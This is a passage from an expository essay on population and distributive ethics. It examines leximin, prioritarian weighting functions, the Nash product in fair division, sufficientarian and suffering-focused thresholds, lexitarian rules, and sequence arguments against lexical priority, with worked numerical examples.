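Leximin avoids the ties, but a tiny change in one person's level can reverse its ranking. *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) illustrates this with two people. Leximin ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2), since the second person is better off and the first is unaffected. But if the first person in (1, 3) loses any amount, even a billionth of a unit, the order reverses. The second person's extra unit affects the ranking only when the first person's level is exactly the same in both outcomes. Lumer, in *Prioritarian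 Welfare Functions*, objects that leximin disregards the better off in all relevant cases. This is an overstatement, since an agent's choice often leaves the worst-off person entirely unaffected, as in the hospital, and leximin then takes the better off into account.

### Leximin as a limit of finite weights

No real-valued function represents leximin when welfare varies continuously, but a family of finite-weight rules approaches it. Nebel's essay reviews a book by Matthew Adler, a legal scholar who favours prioritarian sums of a form named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, also called isoelastic. Each person's welfare *w* contributes

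*g*(*w*) = *w*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

or log *w* if γ = 1. The positive number γ measures aversion to inequality. Both functions applied earlier to Nagel's two children belong to the family: −1/*w* is the case γ = 2, and the square root, apart from a factor of two, is the case γ = 1/2.

When everybody's welfare is above zero in two outcomes and leximin ranks one higher, so does the Atkinson sum for every large enough γ, because the lowest level at which the outcomes differ eventually dominates the comparison. How large γ must be depends on how many people are involved. The smallest whole-number γ for which the sum ranks (1.01, 2, 2) above (1, 100, 100) is 7. With a thousand people in place of the two better-off people, it is 15, and with a million it is 24. For any fixed γ, the sum reverses this ranking once the better-off group is large enough. At γ = 24, that happens when the group reaches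 about 1.7 million.

Although the rankings approach leximin, the scores themselves approach maximin, with its ties. *Budget-feasible Maximum Nash Social Welfare Allocation is Almost Envy-free* (2020) describes the related family of power means, in which we raise each level to the power *p*, average the results and take the *p*th root. For positive welfare, a power mean ranks outcomes exactly as the Atkinson sum with γ = 1 − *p* does. When *p* is 1 it is the ordinary average, and as *p* goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest level. With *p* = −20, (1, 10, 10) and (1, 2, 2) both score about 1.0565, and the first is ahead by roughly one ten-millionth. The first outcome scores higher at every finite *p*, but the difference vanishes in the limit.

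### When somebody is at zero

Some of these finite-weight formulas produce harmful ties well before any limit. The function −1/*w* falls without bound as *w* approaches zero. If we set it to minus infinity there, (0, 10, 10) and (0, 1, 1) both score minus infinity. The same happens with the logarithm and every γ of 1 or more. For γ below 1, the function is finite at zero, and (0, 10, 10) scores higher, as it should.

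The Nash product, which multiplies everybody's welfare levels together, has the same fault. John Nash proposed it for bargaining problems, and *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) notes that maximising it is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of those levels. One person at zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the others have. A proof in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) uses this fact to show that a certain item must go to the one agent who would otherwise have nothing of value. If nobody's welfare is negative, the product is zero exactly when the lowest level is zero. The Nash product and maximin therefore give a score of zero to the same outcomes, even though the product gives some weight to everybody's welfare when all levels are positive.

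The Nash product can also rise when people at negative levels become worse off. For levels of −1, −1 and 10, the product is 10, and lowering the first two people to −5 raises it to 250. *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* (2024) applies the Nash product only to non-negative utilities for this reason. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, restricts examples with square roots to positive welfare because negative numbers have no real square root. Nebel finds problems even with Atkinson functions that are defined below zero. With γ = 3, a person's contribution rises from −0.5 to −0.125 as she falls from −1 to −2, so making her worse off counts as an improvement. With γ = 2/3, a transfer from a worse-off person to a better-off one counts as an improvement when both are below zero.

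Adler acknowledges in a footnote that Atkinson functions need non-negative welfare, or strictly positive welfare when γ is 1 or more. We could restrict these functions to choices in which everyone is certain to have a life worth living, but Nebel replies that there are no such choices. We could also move the zero point down to the worst possible life, but Nebel doubts that a worst possible life exists, since any bad life could contain more suffering.

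More strangely, if we reset zero for each choice to the lowest level anyone has in any available option, adding an option that is worse for everyone can change which of the others is best. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can give them one unit each or give Bob three. With zero at their present level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the first has the higher sum of square roots, 2 against about 1.73. If a third option would make both of them 100 units worse off, zero moves down to that level and the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103). The second now has the higher sum, about 20.15 against 20.10, so helping Bob alone ranks first.

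Researchers in fair division, who study how to share out goods, repair the Nash product by first counting the people with positive utility. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) states the rule, which Caragiannis and others introduced in 2019. It maximises the number of people with positive utility and then, among the allocations that achieve this, maximises the product of the positive utilities. The outcomes (0, 10, 10) and (0, 1, 1) both have two people above zero, so the first ranks higher because its product is 100 rather than 1. When no utility is negative, the repaired rule satisfies Strong Pareto, because lifting somebody above zero raises the count and lifting anybody else raises the product.

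A proof in *Fairness under Equal-Sized Bundles* (2025) shows why the extra tier is needed. In the proof, swapping goods between two agents would increase the product of their utilities, which contradicts the assumption that the original allocation was the best. But if a third agent has zero utility, the product over all agents is zero both before and after the swap, so the proof has to use the product over only the agents with utility above zero.

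The product is worth repairing because it limits envy when people share indivisible goods. If one person envies another's bundle under the rule, removing a single item from that bundle ends the envy, provided the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* shows that no other rule based only on people's utilities guarantees this, even if we allow the removal of any fixed number of items instead of one. But the repair brings back absolute priority at the zero line. It ranks (0, 0.01, 0.01) above (0, 0, 100) because two people are above zero instead of one. In fair division, zero has a natural meaning, since a person at zero receives nothing she values. For lifetime welfare, how compelling that ranking is depends on where we put the zero point.

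### Large losses for tiny gains

The main criticism of leximin concerns cases where there is no tie to break. Leximin ranks (1.01, 2, …, 2) above (1, 100, …, 100), whether the better-off group has two members or eight billion. Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, consider a large population in which everyone is quite poorly off. We can help one member by an arbitrarily small amount or any number of slightly better-off people by an arbitrarily large amount. They think it must at least be permissible to help the many, but this is impermissible under leximin. In the three farmers example, leximin ranks the flood as worse when Ana gains nothing. If the silt raises her level by even a thousandth of a unit, leximin ranks the flood as better, as maximin does.

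Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, shows that, under broad conditions, how a rule ranks outcomes in two-person conflicts determines how it ranks them in general. Under those conditions, a defender can't accept priority for the worse off in conflicts between two people and reject it when one person is up against millions. For example, suppose leximin is applied to three people at (1, 100, 100). By Hammond equity, the outcome is no worse if the first person rises to 1.004 while the second drops to 1.9, and again no worse if the first then rises to 1.008 while the third drops to 1.9. By Strong Pareto, (1.01, 2, 2) is better than the result, so it is also better than (1, 100, 100). With a million people, we would divide the gain of 0.01 into a million smaller gains. d'Aspremont and Gevers call the strict two-person principle "extremist equity" and describe leximin as a dictatorship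 of the lowest position that the choice affects.

Leximin can also favour the more unequal of two outcomes. It ranks (11, 11, 1,000, 1,000) above (10, 100, 1,000, 1,000), a pair that Bosmans and Ooghe use to question Hammond equity. Moving from the second outcome to the first gives the worst-off person one unit, takes 89 from the next worst off, and leaves the two richest unaffected. The Gini index, the most widely used measure of inequality, is about 0.49 in the first outcome and 0.46 in the second. An egalitarian could therefore reject leximin without caring about total welfare. Weak Hammond equity avoids this objection because the changes it favours always reduce inequality across the whole population. Combined with continuity and the other two conditions, it still leads to maximin.

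### Accepting the verdict

Some people accept this implication of leximin because they think one person's happiness can't cancel another's suffering. In their view, any exchange rate between people would allow a majority to sacrifice someone, and using it repeatedly would allow sacrifice after sacrifice. They add that we can rarely identify the worst-off person among billions, so broad measures that reach many badly off people usually have the best chance of helping her. That may bring leximin closer to common sense in practice, but it doesn't change what leximin implies when we do know who is worst off.

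Leximin also appeals to people who want to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. It ranks any population with everybody at 100 above any population with everybody at 1, however large the second population is. To compare populations of different sizes, it needs a rule for when one list of welfare levels ends before any difference appears. The usual rule ranks the longer list higher, which makes one happy person better than nobody. Two populations are then equally good only if they have the same number of people at each level, so there are few ties here too.

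Leximin can count adding a person with a good life as making the world worse, even when nobody else is made worse off. It ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2, 3), because the lists tie at 1 and then 3 is higher than 2. One suggested repair is to cross out the levels that both lists share and apply leximin to what remains. Adding the person then improves the world, but the ranking is circular, because (2) beats (1, 3, 3), (1, 3, 3) beats (3), and (3) beats (2). The difficulty extends beyond leximin. Any transitive ranking leads to the Repugnant Conclusion if adding good lives never makes things worse and an equal distribution with a higher total is always better than an unequal one for the same people.

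### Finite weights and their own extremes

Most theorists of distribution respond by giving up absolute priority. Leximin ranks (1.01, 2) above (1, 100), but summing *g*(*w*) = −1/*w* across people gives about −1.49 for the first and −1.01 for the second, so one better-off person's gain is enough to reverse the ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, anonymity, Pigou–Dalton, continuity and independence from unaffected people must be prioritarian with finite weights. Leximin satisfies all of these except continuity.

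Finite weights have a problem at the other extreme, because enough trivial benefits to the best off can outweigh a large benefit to the worst off. With −1/*w*, raising one person from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to the score, while taking a hundredth of a unit from someone at 100 lowers it by about a millionth. If raising the worst-off person from 1 to 2 requires taking that hundredth from each of half a million people at 100, the score is higher when the worst-off person stays at 1.

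A less obvious difficulty is that modest priority in small conflicts can commit us to nearly absolute priority in large ones. Nebel and Stefánsson begin with a preference that looks reasonable. At every level *w*, it is better for two people to be at *w* than for one to be at *w* − 0.9 and the other at *w* + 1. The equal outcome has only a tenth of a unit less total welfare. For a prioritarian, this preference implies that each unit of welfare is worth less than nine tenths of the unit just below it. If the last unit before *w* is worth 1, all the units above *w* together are worth less than 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which is 9. The eight units just below *w* are worth more than 11.9. So no gain above *w*, however large, can make up for a loss of eight units below it.

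The result holds for any number of people. The prioritarian has to reject a change in which half the population loses eight units each and the other half gains a million each, even if everybody starts with an excellent life. Nebel and Stefánsson consider this implausible, though less extreme than leximin. A prioritarian can avoid this conclusion by giving up the small preference at some levels, or can accept the large one.

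### Priority without adding up

In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne look for a position between leximin and finite weights. They want the worst-off person's gain to outweigh sufficiently small losses to the best off, no matter how many people bear those losses. They also want a large enough gain for everybody else to outweigh a small enough loss to one person, which leximin rules out. Together, these requirements conflict with two standard conditions, Acyclicity and Replication Invariance. Acyclicity rules out cycles in which each outcome is better than the next and the last is better than the first. Replication Invariance requires the ranking of two outcomes to stay the same if we copy everyone in both the same number of times.

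They illustrate the conflict with 100 people at 0 and 400 people at 200. Suppose the priority condition says that a gain of 3 for one of the poor outweighs a loss of 1 for every rich person:

1. Raise one poor person to 3 and lower all the rich to 199. This is an improvement.
2. Do the same for each of the other poor people in turn. After 100 improvements, the poor are all at 3 and the rich are all at 100. By Acyclicity, the starting point is not better than this.
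3. Now consider just five people. Suppose the aggregation condition says that (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100), since four people gain 100 and one loses 3.
4. Copy everybody in both outcomes 100 times. By Replication Invariance, the starting point in step 1 is better than the end point in step 2, which contradicts step 2.

The proof works for any other numbers in the two conditions. A similar argument applies to permissible choice. If all 101 outcomes are available, each of the first hundred is impermissible because the next one is available, and the last is impermissible because the first is available.

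Dropping Replication Invariance allows a rule called the geometric Gini. It gives the best-off person's welfare a weight of 1, the next person's a weight of 2, then 4, 8 and so on down to the worst off. Every weight is positive, so the rule satisfies Strong Pareto. The worst-off person's weight is always greater than all the others combined, yet a large enough gain for the others can still outweigh her loss. However, the priority given to the worst off rises with population size. The rule ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, but ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. Fleurbaey and colleagues find Replication Invariance too compelling to give up, though they concede that inequality might be more alarming in a larger population because more people are disadvantaged.

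Another model compares complaints. A person's complaint against an outcome is how far it leaves her below the best she could have had, after applying prioritarian weights, and the better outcome is the one whose largest complaint is smaller. Millions of small complaints never outweigh a large one, and a better-off person's complaint can still outweigh a worse-off person's if she has enough at stake. But comparing outcomes two at a time can produce a cycle. If we weight well-being by taking its square root, (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15).

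Measuring complaints against everything available avoids the circle, because there is always at least one option that minimizes the largest complaint. But the choice between two options can then depend on a third. Suppose the options are (0, 4, 16), (1, 4, 15) and (0, 0, 25). With square roots as weights, the largest complaints are 1, about 1.13 and 2, so the first option is the right choice. If the third option is removed, the rich person can no longer complain about missing 25. The largest complaint against the first option is still 1, but the largest against the second falls to about 0.13, so the second is now the right choice.

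This violates a condition called Alpha, which requires a permissible option to stay permissible when other options are removed. Adding Alpha brings back the impossibility, and Fleurbaey and colleagues disagree about whether to accept Alpha. Two of the three accept it and so reject this way of avoiding the impossibility. The third replies that several standard theories violate Alpha, including one that permits any option at least as good as the average of those available. Their remaining proposal keeps absolute priority for people below a poverty line and allows gains and losses to be added up among them.

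## Thresholds for suffering and for having enough

A poverty line gives priority to everyone below it, whereas maximin gives priority only to those at the lowest level. Sufficientarians draw a similar line because they hold that what matters morally is that people have enough. Some suffering-focused views also draw one, counting only suffering, or only suffering above a certain severity. Whether these views produce harmful ties depends on what the value function measures about people on each side of the line.

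The simplest function counts the people below the line, as official poverty rates do. If the line is at 10, then (9, 20, 20) and (−50, 11, 11) tie, because each has one person below it. Yet everyone is worse off in the second outcome, where the first person has a terrible life instead of nearly enough and the other two have nine units less each. The headcount therefore violates even Weak Pareto, which maximin satisfies. It also ranks lifting one person from 9.9 to 10 as an improvement even if that requires pushing another from 9 to −50, because the number of people below the line falls from two to one.

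We can avoid this by adding up how far each person falls short. On this rule (9, 20, 20) has a total shortfall of 1 and (−50, 11, 11) has a total of 60, so pushing a badly off person further down now makes the outcome worse. But (9, 11, 11) also has a total of 1, so it ties with (9, 20, 20), although two people are nine units worse off and nobody is better off. Squaring the shortfalls would give extra weight to the deepest ones, but it would not break this tie, because any function of only the levels below 10 treats 20 and 11 alike. The rule also gives Ana no reason to leave the sluice gate shut if the line is at 2, because her own shortfall is 1 either way and her neighbours have none at 10 or at 2.

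### Counting only suffering

The simplest form of negative utilitarianism scores an outcome only by the total suffering in it. If a woman has 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, wiping out her happiness leaves the score at −5. A shortfall rule with its line at zero would score the loss as worse, because her overall welfare would drop from 95 to −5, which is below the line.

A narrower version counts only extreme suffering. A hospital could then stop setting broken bones without making the outcome worse, as long as nobody's pain became extreme, and a world with a billion people in constant moderate pain would tie with one in which nobody hurts. The more severe suffering has to be before it counts, the more outcomes tie. Under all of these rules, an uninhabited planet gets the best possible score, the same as a world of billions of happy people who have enough and never suffer. The outcomes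 tie even though side effects may give an agent practical reasons to avoid many of these harms.

### What a second tier repairs

A sufficientarian can add a second principle for welfare above the line, and a negative utilitarian can add a second tier for happiness and milder suffering. Knutsson gives an example with two kinds of harm, in which each outcome is a pair of negative numbers, the first counting tortures and the second counting headaches. The outcome (−1, −5) is better than (−2, −4) because it contains one fewer torture. A lexical view still allows us to add up harms, one position at a time.

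Adding total welfare as a second tier removes every Pareto-violating tie from the headcount and the shortfall rule, as it does from maximin. Lexical negative utilitarianism can violate Strong Pareto even without a tie. Suppose a man would gladly put up with a headache for a year of happiness, and nobody else is affected. If all suffering belongs to the first tier, the view ranks the outcome with neither the headache nor the happiness higher, although it is worse for him. A defender could reserve the first tier for extreme suffering, such as years of torture, and claim that no amount of happiness makes up for it even within a single life, which is more plausible than the same claim about headaches.

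Adding a second tier also doesn't change how the first tier ranks outcomes. A headcount still favours pushing one person from 9 to −50 to lift another from 9.9 to 10, and a shortfall rule still ranks (9.01, 10, 10) above (9, 1,000,000, 1,000,000). Lexical negative utilitarianism ranks an uninhabited planet above any world that contains a single case of extreme suffering, however good the rest of that world is. Knutsson distinguishes an unrestricted form of the view, on which no good of any kind can counterbalance such suffering, from a restricted form, on which happiness cannot but some other good perhaps could. The restricted form avoids this ranking only if the world contains enough of that other good.

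### The lexitarian rule

*Lexitarian Population Ethics* (Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa, 2026) gives a general rule for ranking outcomes by tiers of utility. A social planner has several utility functions, ranked by importance. She adds up each function over the population and compares two outcomes by the most important function whose totals differ. If the first function measures health and nutrition and the second measures self-fulfilment, medicine for the sick can justify somewhat less food for others, but art classes cannot. Unlike leximin, the rule allows trade-offs within a tier. If the poorest person lives on 400 grams of rice a day, leximin forbids a cut to 390 grams, however much food it would bring to millions of others. A lexitarian planner can weigh the poorest person's loss against the others' gain.

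The planner describes an outcome by counting how many people occupy each "position", such as being well fed. Two positions are comparable if enough people in either one would be at least as good as a single person in the other. Rusonik and colleagues prove that a ranking takes the lexitarian form, with utilities of zero or more, exactly when it satisfies four axioms:

- The ranking is complete and transitive.
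- Union: adding the same group of people to two populations never changes which is better.
- Monotonicity: any population is at least as good as no population at all.
- Restricted Archimedeanity: if population K is better than population L, then adding enough copies of K to one population and equally many copies of L to another makes the first better, whatever the two were like to begin with. This has to hold only if all the positions involved are comparable.

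Rusonik and colleagues suggest that the first function could record whether a person has enough, the second how far her needs are met, and the third her wants. They say that this lets the rule include sufficientarian ideas without ignoring Pareto improvements. These functions do break the ties described above, but the four axioms do not require them. A planner who only counts the people who have enough also satisfies all four. Whether a lexitarian ranking respects Strong Pareto therefore depends on whether every gain to a person raises some function on the planner's list. Rusonik and colleagues would allow a society to decide that space tourism is not a need, and a planner who then left it off the list would be indifferent between letting well-fed people take their trips and cancelling them all.

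Monotonicity is awkward for suffering-focused views because it implies that adding people who are tortured all their lives never makes a population worse. Rusonik and colleagues adopt it because they do not want a planner to decide that certain lives are not worth living, and they note that a version of their result holds without it. With a fixed population, a suffering-focused planner could keep the axiom by starting her scale at the worst possible torment and measuring relief from there, but she would have to assume that a worst possible torment exists.

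The definition of a position also matters, as their example of food and space trips shows. Suppose each position describes a whole person, and all the well-fed positions belong to a higher tier than the starving ones. A well-fed person counts for 1, or for 1.1 if she also goes into space. Twelve well-fed people who stay on Earth add up to 12 on the first tier. If one of them starves and the other eleven go into space, the total is 12.1, so the planner prefers to let one person starve. To prevent this, the planner can count each person twice, once in a food position and once in a travel position, and compare food first. But then a trip has the same value whether the traveller is hungry or well fed.

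Exact ties on the first tier almost never happen, yet governments fund operas while some of their citizens are still hungry. Rusonik and colleagues reply that nobody can measure hunger exactly, so a government might fund an opera with sums too small to make a noticeable difference to nutrition. But officials could defend each further grant in the same way, and a hundred unnoticeable cuts could together leave people visibly hungry.

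### The sequence argument

A planner sorts needs into tiers by asking, for example, whether there is a number *n* such that depriving *n* children of education is worse than leaving one child hungry. If there is, food and education belong to the same tier. Her answers must be consistent because comparability is transitive. If, at every step from boredom to starvation, a thousand people with one problem are together at least as badly off as one person with the next, slightly worse problem, then boredom and starvation belong to the same tier.

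Critics use chains like this against every lexical threshold. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, sketches one that runs from torture through a terrible disease, a less serious disease, a severe headache and a moderate headache to a mild one. A full version has many more steps, so that neighbouring harms are very similar. The argument has three premises:

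1. For any number of people who suffer one of these harms, some larger number suffering the next milder harm would be worse.
2. "Worse than" is transitive.
3. Finitely many steps lead from torture to a mild headache.

Suppose there are 100 levels of pain, from a mild headache at level 1 to torture at level 100, and that a thousand people suffering at one level is worse than one person suffering at the next level up. One person at level 100 is then less bad than a thousand at level 99, which is less bad than a million at level 98, and so on down to level 1, where the number of people is a 1 followed by 297 zeros. It follows that, for any number of people who are tortured, some number of mild headaches would be worse. That number is enormous, but a lexical view has to hold that no number of headaches would be enough.

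Most defenders of lexical views attack the first premise. Denying it means that at some level there is a number of people, *m*, such that no number of people at the next level down would be worse. If any two outcomes are comparable, it follows that *m* people at the upper level are at least as bad as any number at the lower level. Since one more sufferer always makes things worse, they are strictly worse than any such number. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, whose version Knutsson follows, conclude that a lexical view has to draw this sharp distinction between two harms that differ only marginally.

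### Accepting a break

Some philosophers accept the gulf. Knutsson reports that it does not worry Rabinowicz, though Rabinowicz's co-author Arrhenius finds it implausible. Justin Klocksiem places the line between discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, and genuine pain, such as a broken bone. On his view, a long enough episode of pain is worse than any length of discomfort.

Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, argues that such a break can be both sudden and gradual. Hedonists already accept one such break, because they think that no number of neutral experiences is as bad as a single slightly unpleasant one. Vinding suggests that pain might begin the same way, with a small first step along a new dimension. In his toy model, one neural circuit produces discomfort, a second produces pain, and the lexical difference appears as soon as the second becomes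 active. In *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (2020), he says that the line should depend on how bad an experience feels and not on its external cause, so nobody has to name the exact temperature at which a hot object starts to cause lexically worse suffering.

The comparison with neutral experiences supports less than it seems to, because neutral experiences have no disvalue to add up, whereas a billion discomforts add up to a great deal on Vinding's own view. Yet the faintest activity in the second circuit outweighs all of those discomforts. The essay *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* illustrates the problem with a "mugging". Someone threatens to inflict extreme suffering on one person unless you inflict barely less than extreme suffering on a million people. On the lexical view, you must agree, even if the million is raised to a billion or any higher number.

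A defender who comments on the essay denies that "barely less than extreme" suffering lies a few small steps from the extreme kind. If we start at 1 and subtract 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on, the number keeps falling but never reaches 0.2, because the subtractions add up to only 1/2. Suffering might likewise become milder at every step without ever crossing the line. But the example works because the steps shrink. If suffering comes in every intermediate degree, finitely many steps of equal size will cover the distance, so the defender's argument requires a gap in the scale.

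Erik Carlson has an account of why there might be a threshold, at least for good lives. He thinks that a life with very high welfare needs all or most of a list of goods such as knowledge, friendship, freedom and purposeful activity, so adding more of what a poor life already contains never makes it excellent. At some step a new kind of good has to be added, and he argues that this step is never arbitrarily small. If he is right, critics beg the question when they assume that neighbouring lives in a sequence always differ only marginally in value. Critics could instead describe the steps in factual terms, such as one more minute of friendship in a lifetime, but then it is no longer obvious that each step makes only a marginal difference to value. The account is less convincing for pain, because it is harder to say what new ingredient distinguishes a severe headache from a slightly worse one.

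Putting the line at a total amount of suffering would stop the mugging, because enough people just short of extreme suffering would together cross it. The essay objects that in a world just below the line, even enormous happiness for billions could not justify the extra pain of someone stepping on a Lego brick. Whether a large pleasure justified a small pain could also depend on whether somebody broke a leg ten thousand years ago or in another galaxy. Putting the line at a level of intensity at least lets us ignore people whom our choice does not affect.

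### Vague thresholds and degrees of truth

Sequence arguments resemble the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Suppose there are a thousand people, the first 2.5 metres tall and each a millimetre shorter than the one before. A millimetre seems too small a difference to separate a tall person from one who is not, but if it never does, the last person counts as tall at about 1.5 metres. We reject that conclusion and say that "tall" is vague, and some philosophers say the same of "worse than".

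*Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas 2021) gives a case in which the diagnosis is clearly right. In this case, one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. For any pleasure, a slightly weaker one that lasts twice as long would seem to outdo it. Repeating this step implies that a barely noticeable pleasure outdoes an ecstatic one if it lasts long enough. But to outdo an ecstatic pleasure, it would have to be ecstatic itself, which is absurd. The mistake must be at the step where the pleasure stops being ecstatic, and it is vague which step that is.

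Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, explains how this is possible. It holds that a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making our words precise. Every acceptable way of making "ecstasy" precise has ecstasy end at some step, so it is true that there is a break. But the step varies between them, so it is not true of any particular step that the break is there. On this theory, a defender of lexical priority can accept that a break exists without having to accept that it lies between any particular pair of neighbours.

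Thomas's example works because the definition of "outdo" contains the vague word "ecstatic". The badness of an outcome would have to depend on a similarly vague category, such as "unbearable", and a critic may doubt that anything so important depends on a vague word. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, answers that ordinary morality routinely relies on vague categories. Whether an act is permissible can depend on whether consent was informed, for example, and there are borderline cases of informed consent. But while vagueness explains why we cannot find the break, a theory on which there is one still gives enormous weight to a difference we can barely detect.

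Knutsson gives up the assumption that every statement is either true or false and lets truth come in degrees from 0 to 1. He does not rely on vagueness and asks only whether the sequence argument remains valid. The answer depends on how we restate transitivity. Suppose that at each of a hundred steps it is true to degree 0.99 that the larger number of milder harms is at least as bad. On a strong form of transitivity, a conclusion is at least as true as the less true of its two premises, so it is still true to degree 0.99 that the headaches at the end are at least as bad as the torture. On a weaker form, the premises' shortfalls from full truth add up, so the guaranteed degree of truth falls to 0.98 after two steps, 0.97 after three, and 0 after a hundred.

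Knutsson finds that several strong forms of transitivity, together with a form of completeness, make the sequence argument valid, and that weaker forms make it invalid. He tentatively judges almost all the forms that make it valid intuitively problematic, though a few moderate ones may be acceptable. Vinding treats lexical priority as a matter of degree. In one of his models, each state of suffering is lexically worse than the next milder one to degree 0.01. These degrees add up, so a state is fully lexically worse than one a hundred steps milder.

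These models replace the sharp break with a gradual change in degree of truth, but they are hard to act on. If a doctor can treat either one patient in agony or a million in moderate pain, it is unclear what she should do when it is 0.5 true that the agony is worse. Knutsson leaves open what a degree of truth is. Until someone settles this, his result shows a gap in the sequence argument but does not provide a ranking that an agent could follow.

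### Spreading the priority over several steps

Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, keeps ordinary logic and relies on the difference between strong and weak lexicality. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. In the sequence of one stubbed toe, one second of torment, two seconds and three seconds, enough stubbed toes are worse than one second of torment, enough one-second torments are worse than a two-second one, and enough two-second torments are worse than a three-second one. Enough of each harm is therefore worse than the next harm in the sequence, yet the last is worse than any number of the first. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that such a sequence exists whenever one harm is weakly but not strongly worse than another.

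This refutes a loosely stated version of the sequence argument, which assumes only that enough of the milder harm can outweigh *one* instance of the graver harm. The first premise above covers any number of instances, and Vinding's view violates it at the first step, because no number of stubbed toes outweighs three separate seconds of torment. The view therefore still has a gulf between neighbouring harms, which appears at three seconds instead of one.

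The view must also give up separability, the principle that which outcome is better does not depend on people the choice doesn't affect. Suppose three people each suffer one second of torment, and a million stubbed toes are worse than one such second. If separability holds, replacing each person's torment in turn with a million stubbed toes makes things worse every time, whatever is happening to the others. Three million stubbed toes are then worse than three seconds of torment, which contradicts the starting assumption. Nebel, building on a proof by Karsten Klint Jensen, shows more generally that weak lexicality implies strong lexicality given separability, transitivity and completeness.

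Vinding allows for a version in which one person endures all three seconds without a break. In other examples, the suffering becomes unbearable when three kinds of torture, or several components such as despair and intense pain, occur together. A third second is plausibly worse for someone who has just been through two, so giving up separability within a single mind is a small concession. But suppose separability still holds between people. Since enough stubbed toes outweigh two seconds of torment for one person, enough of them also outweigh two seconds each for any number of people. No number of stubbed toes outweighs one person's three seconds. Given completeness and transitivity, one person's three seconds must then be worse than two seconds each for any number of people, so the lexical break reappears between two seconds and three.

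Another way to get weak lexicality is to let the total disvalue of mild harms approach a limit as their number grows. This also violates separability.

### Weaker superiority

Nebel keeps separability and transitivity and gives up completeness. He describes well-being on two dimensions, which he calls important and trivial, and adds up each across people. The important one might include friendship and knowledge, and the trivial one mild sensory pleasures. Two thresholds, Δ on the important dimension and δ on the trivial one, determine how outcomes compare. With Δ = 10 and δ = 1,000, the rules are as follows:

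- An advantage of more than 10 on the important dimension outweighs any disadvantage on the trivial one.
- A smaller advantage on the important dimension outweighs less than 100 times as much on the trivial one. For example, an advantage of 1 outweighs a disadvantage of 99.
- If the trivial disadvantage is larger than that, neither outcome is better and they are not equally good.
- If one outcome is at least as good on both dimensions and better on one, it is better.

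The last rule means that a loss on either dimension with no gain on the other always makes an outcome worse, so the view avoids the ties that a headcount produces. It is also less extreme than strict lexical priority. Suppose we can relieve either a few hours of a tortured prisoner's agony or the minor headaches of a great many people. Nebel thinks we may do either if there are enough headaches, but that relieving the headaches would be wrong if we could instead spare the prisoner a whole year of torture.

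The important dimension keeps some of its priority, because no advantage on the trivial dimension ever outweighs a loss on the important one, however small. Nebel proves that separability and transitivity make this unavoidable. If some number of headaches were worse than one hour of agony, we could multiply both sides until the headaches were worse than a lifetime of agony. So it is always permissible to relieve the prisoner, even for a minute, rather than any number of people with headaches.

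To answer the sequence argument, Nebel now has to claim only that at some step, no number of the slightly milder harms is worse than the more severe one. He doesn't have to claim that the more severe harm is worse than any number of the milder ones. He attributes the remaining oddity to the vagueness of the thresholds. Thornley objects in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that this requires radical incompleteness, so that vast numbers of outcomes are neither better nor worse than one another nor equally good. Nebel says in a note that he has come to seriously doubt that such incomparability is possible. Without it, his view would no longer differ from strong lexical priority.

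### Whether ordinary totals avoid the problem

Nebel and Thornley both argue that people who reject lexical priority have a similar problem. Take a sequence of lives from excellent to horrible, each with a nanosecond less of mild pleasure than the one before. Someone who adds up welfare thinks that any number of excellent lives is better than any number of horrible ones. So she has to accept that at some point in the sequence, any number of lives of one kind is better than any number of the next kind. This happens where lives stop being worth living. Thornley shows that she can avoid this only by accepting a radical incompleteness of her own, and concludes that the sequence argument gives us little reason to abandon lexical views.

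The two breaks differ, however, in how much it matters to cross them. Someone who adds up welfare can accept that the line between good and bad lives is sharp and still give almost no weight to a single crossing. If one life has a value of 0.001 and the next has a value of −0.001, moving a person from the first to the second lowers the total by only 0.002, which a tiny benefit to somebody else can offset. On a strict lexical view, moving one person across the threshold for extreme suffering outweighs all lower-tier benefits to any number of people.

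## Infinite value and infinite disvalue

To express strict lexical priority in a single number, we have to make the graver harm infinitely bad. Suppose that no number of mild headaches is as bad as the death of one innocent person, and that each headache has a disutility, or negative utility, of 1. If a death has a disutility of a million, then 1,000,001 headaches are worse than a death. Raising the death's disutility to a trillion, or lowering each headache's, only increases the number of headaches required. Enough headaches can exceed any finite disutility, so the death's disutility must be infinite.

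Frank Jackson and Michael Smith made this argument in 2006. Colyvan, Cox and Steele repeated it in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (2010) while asking whether decision theory favours consequentialism. They conclude that standard decision theory can accommodate some versions of rival ethical theories, but others fit it less easily.

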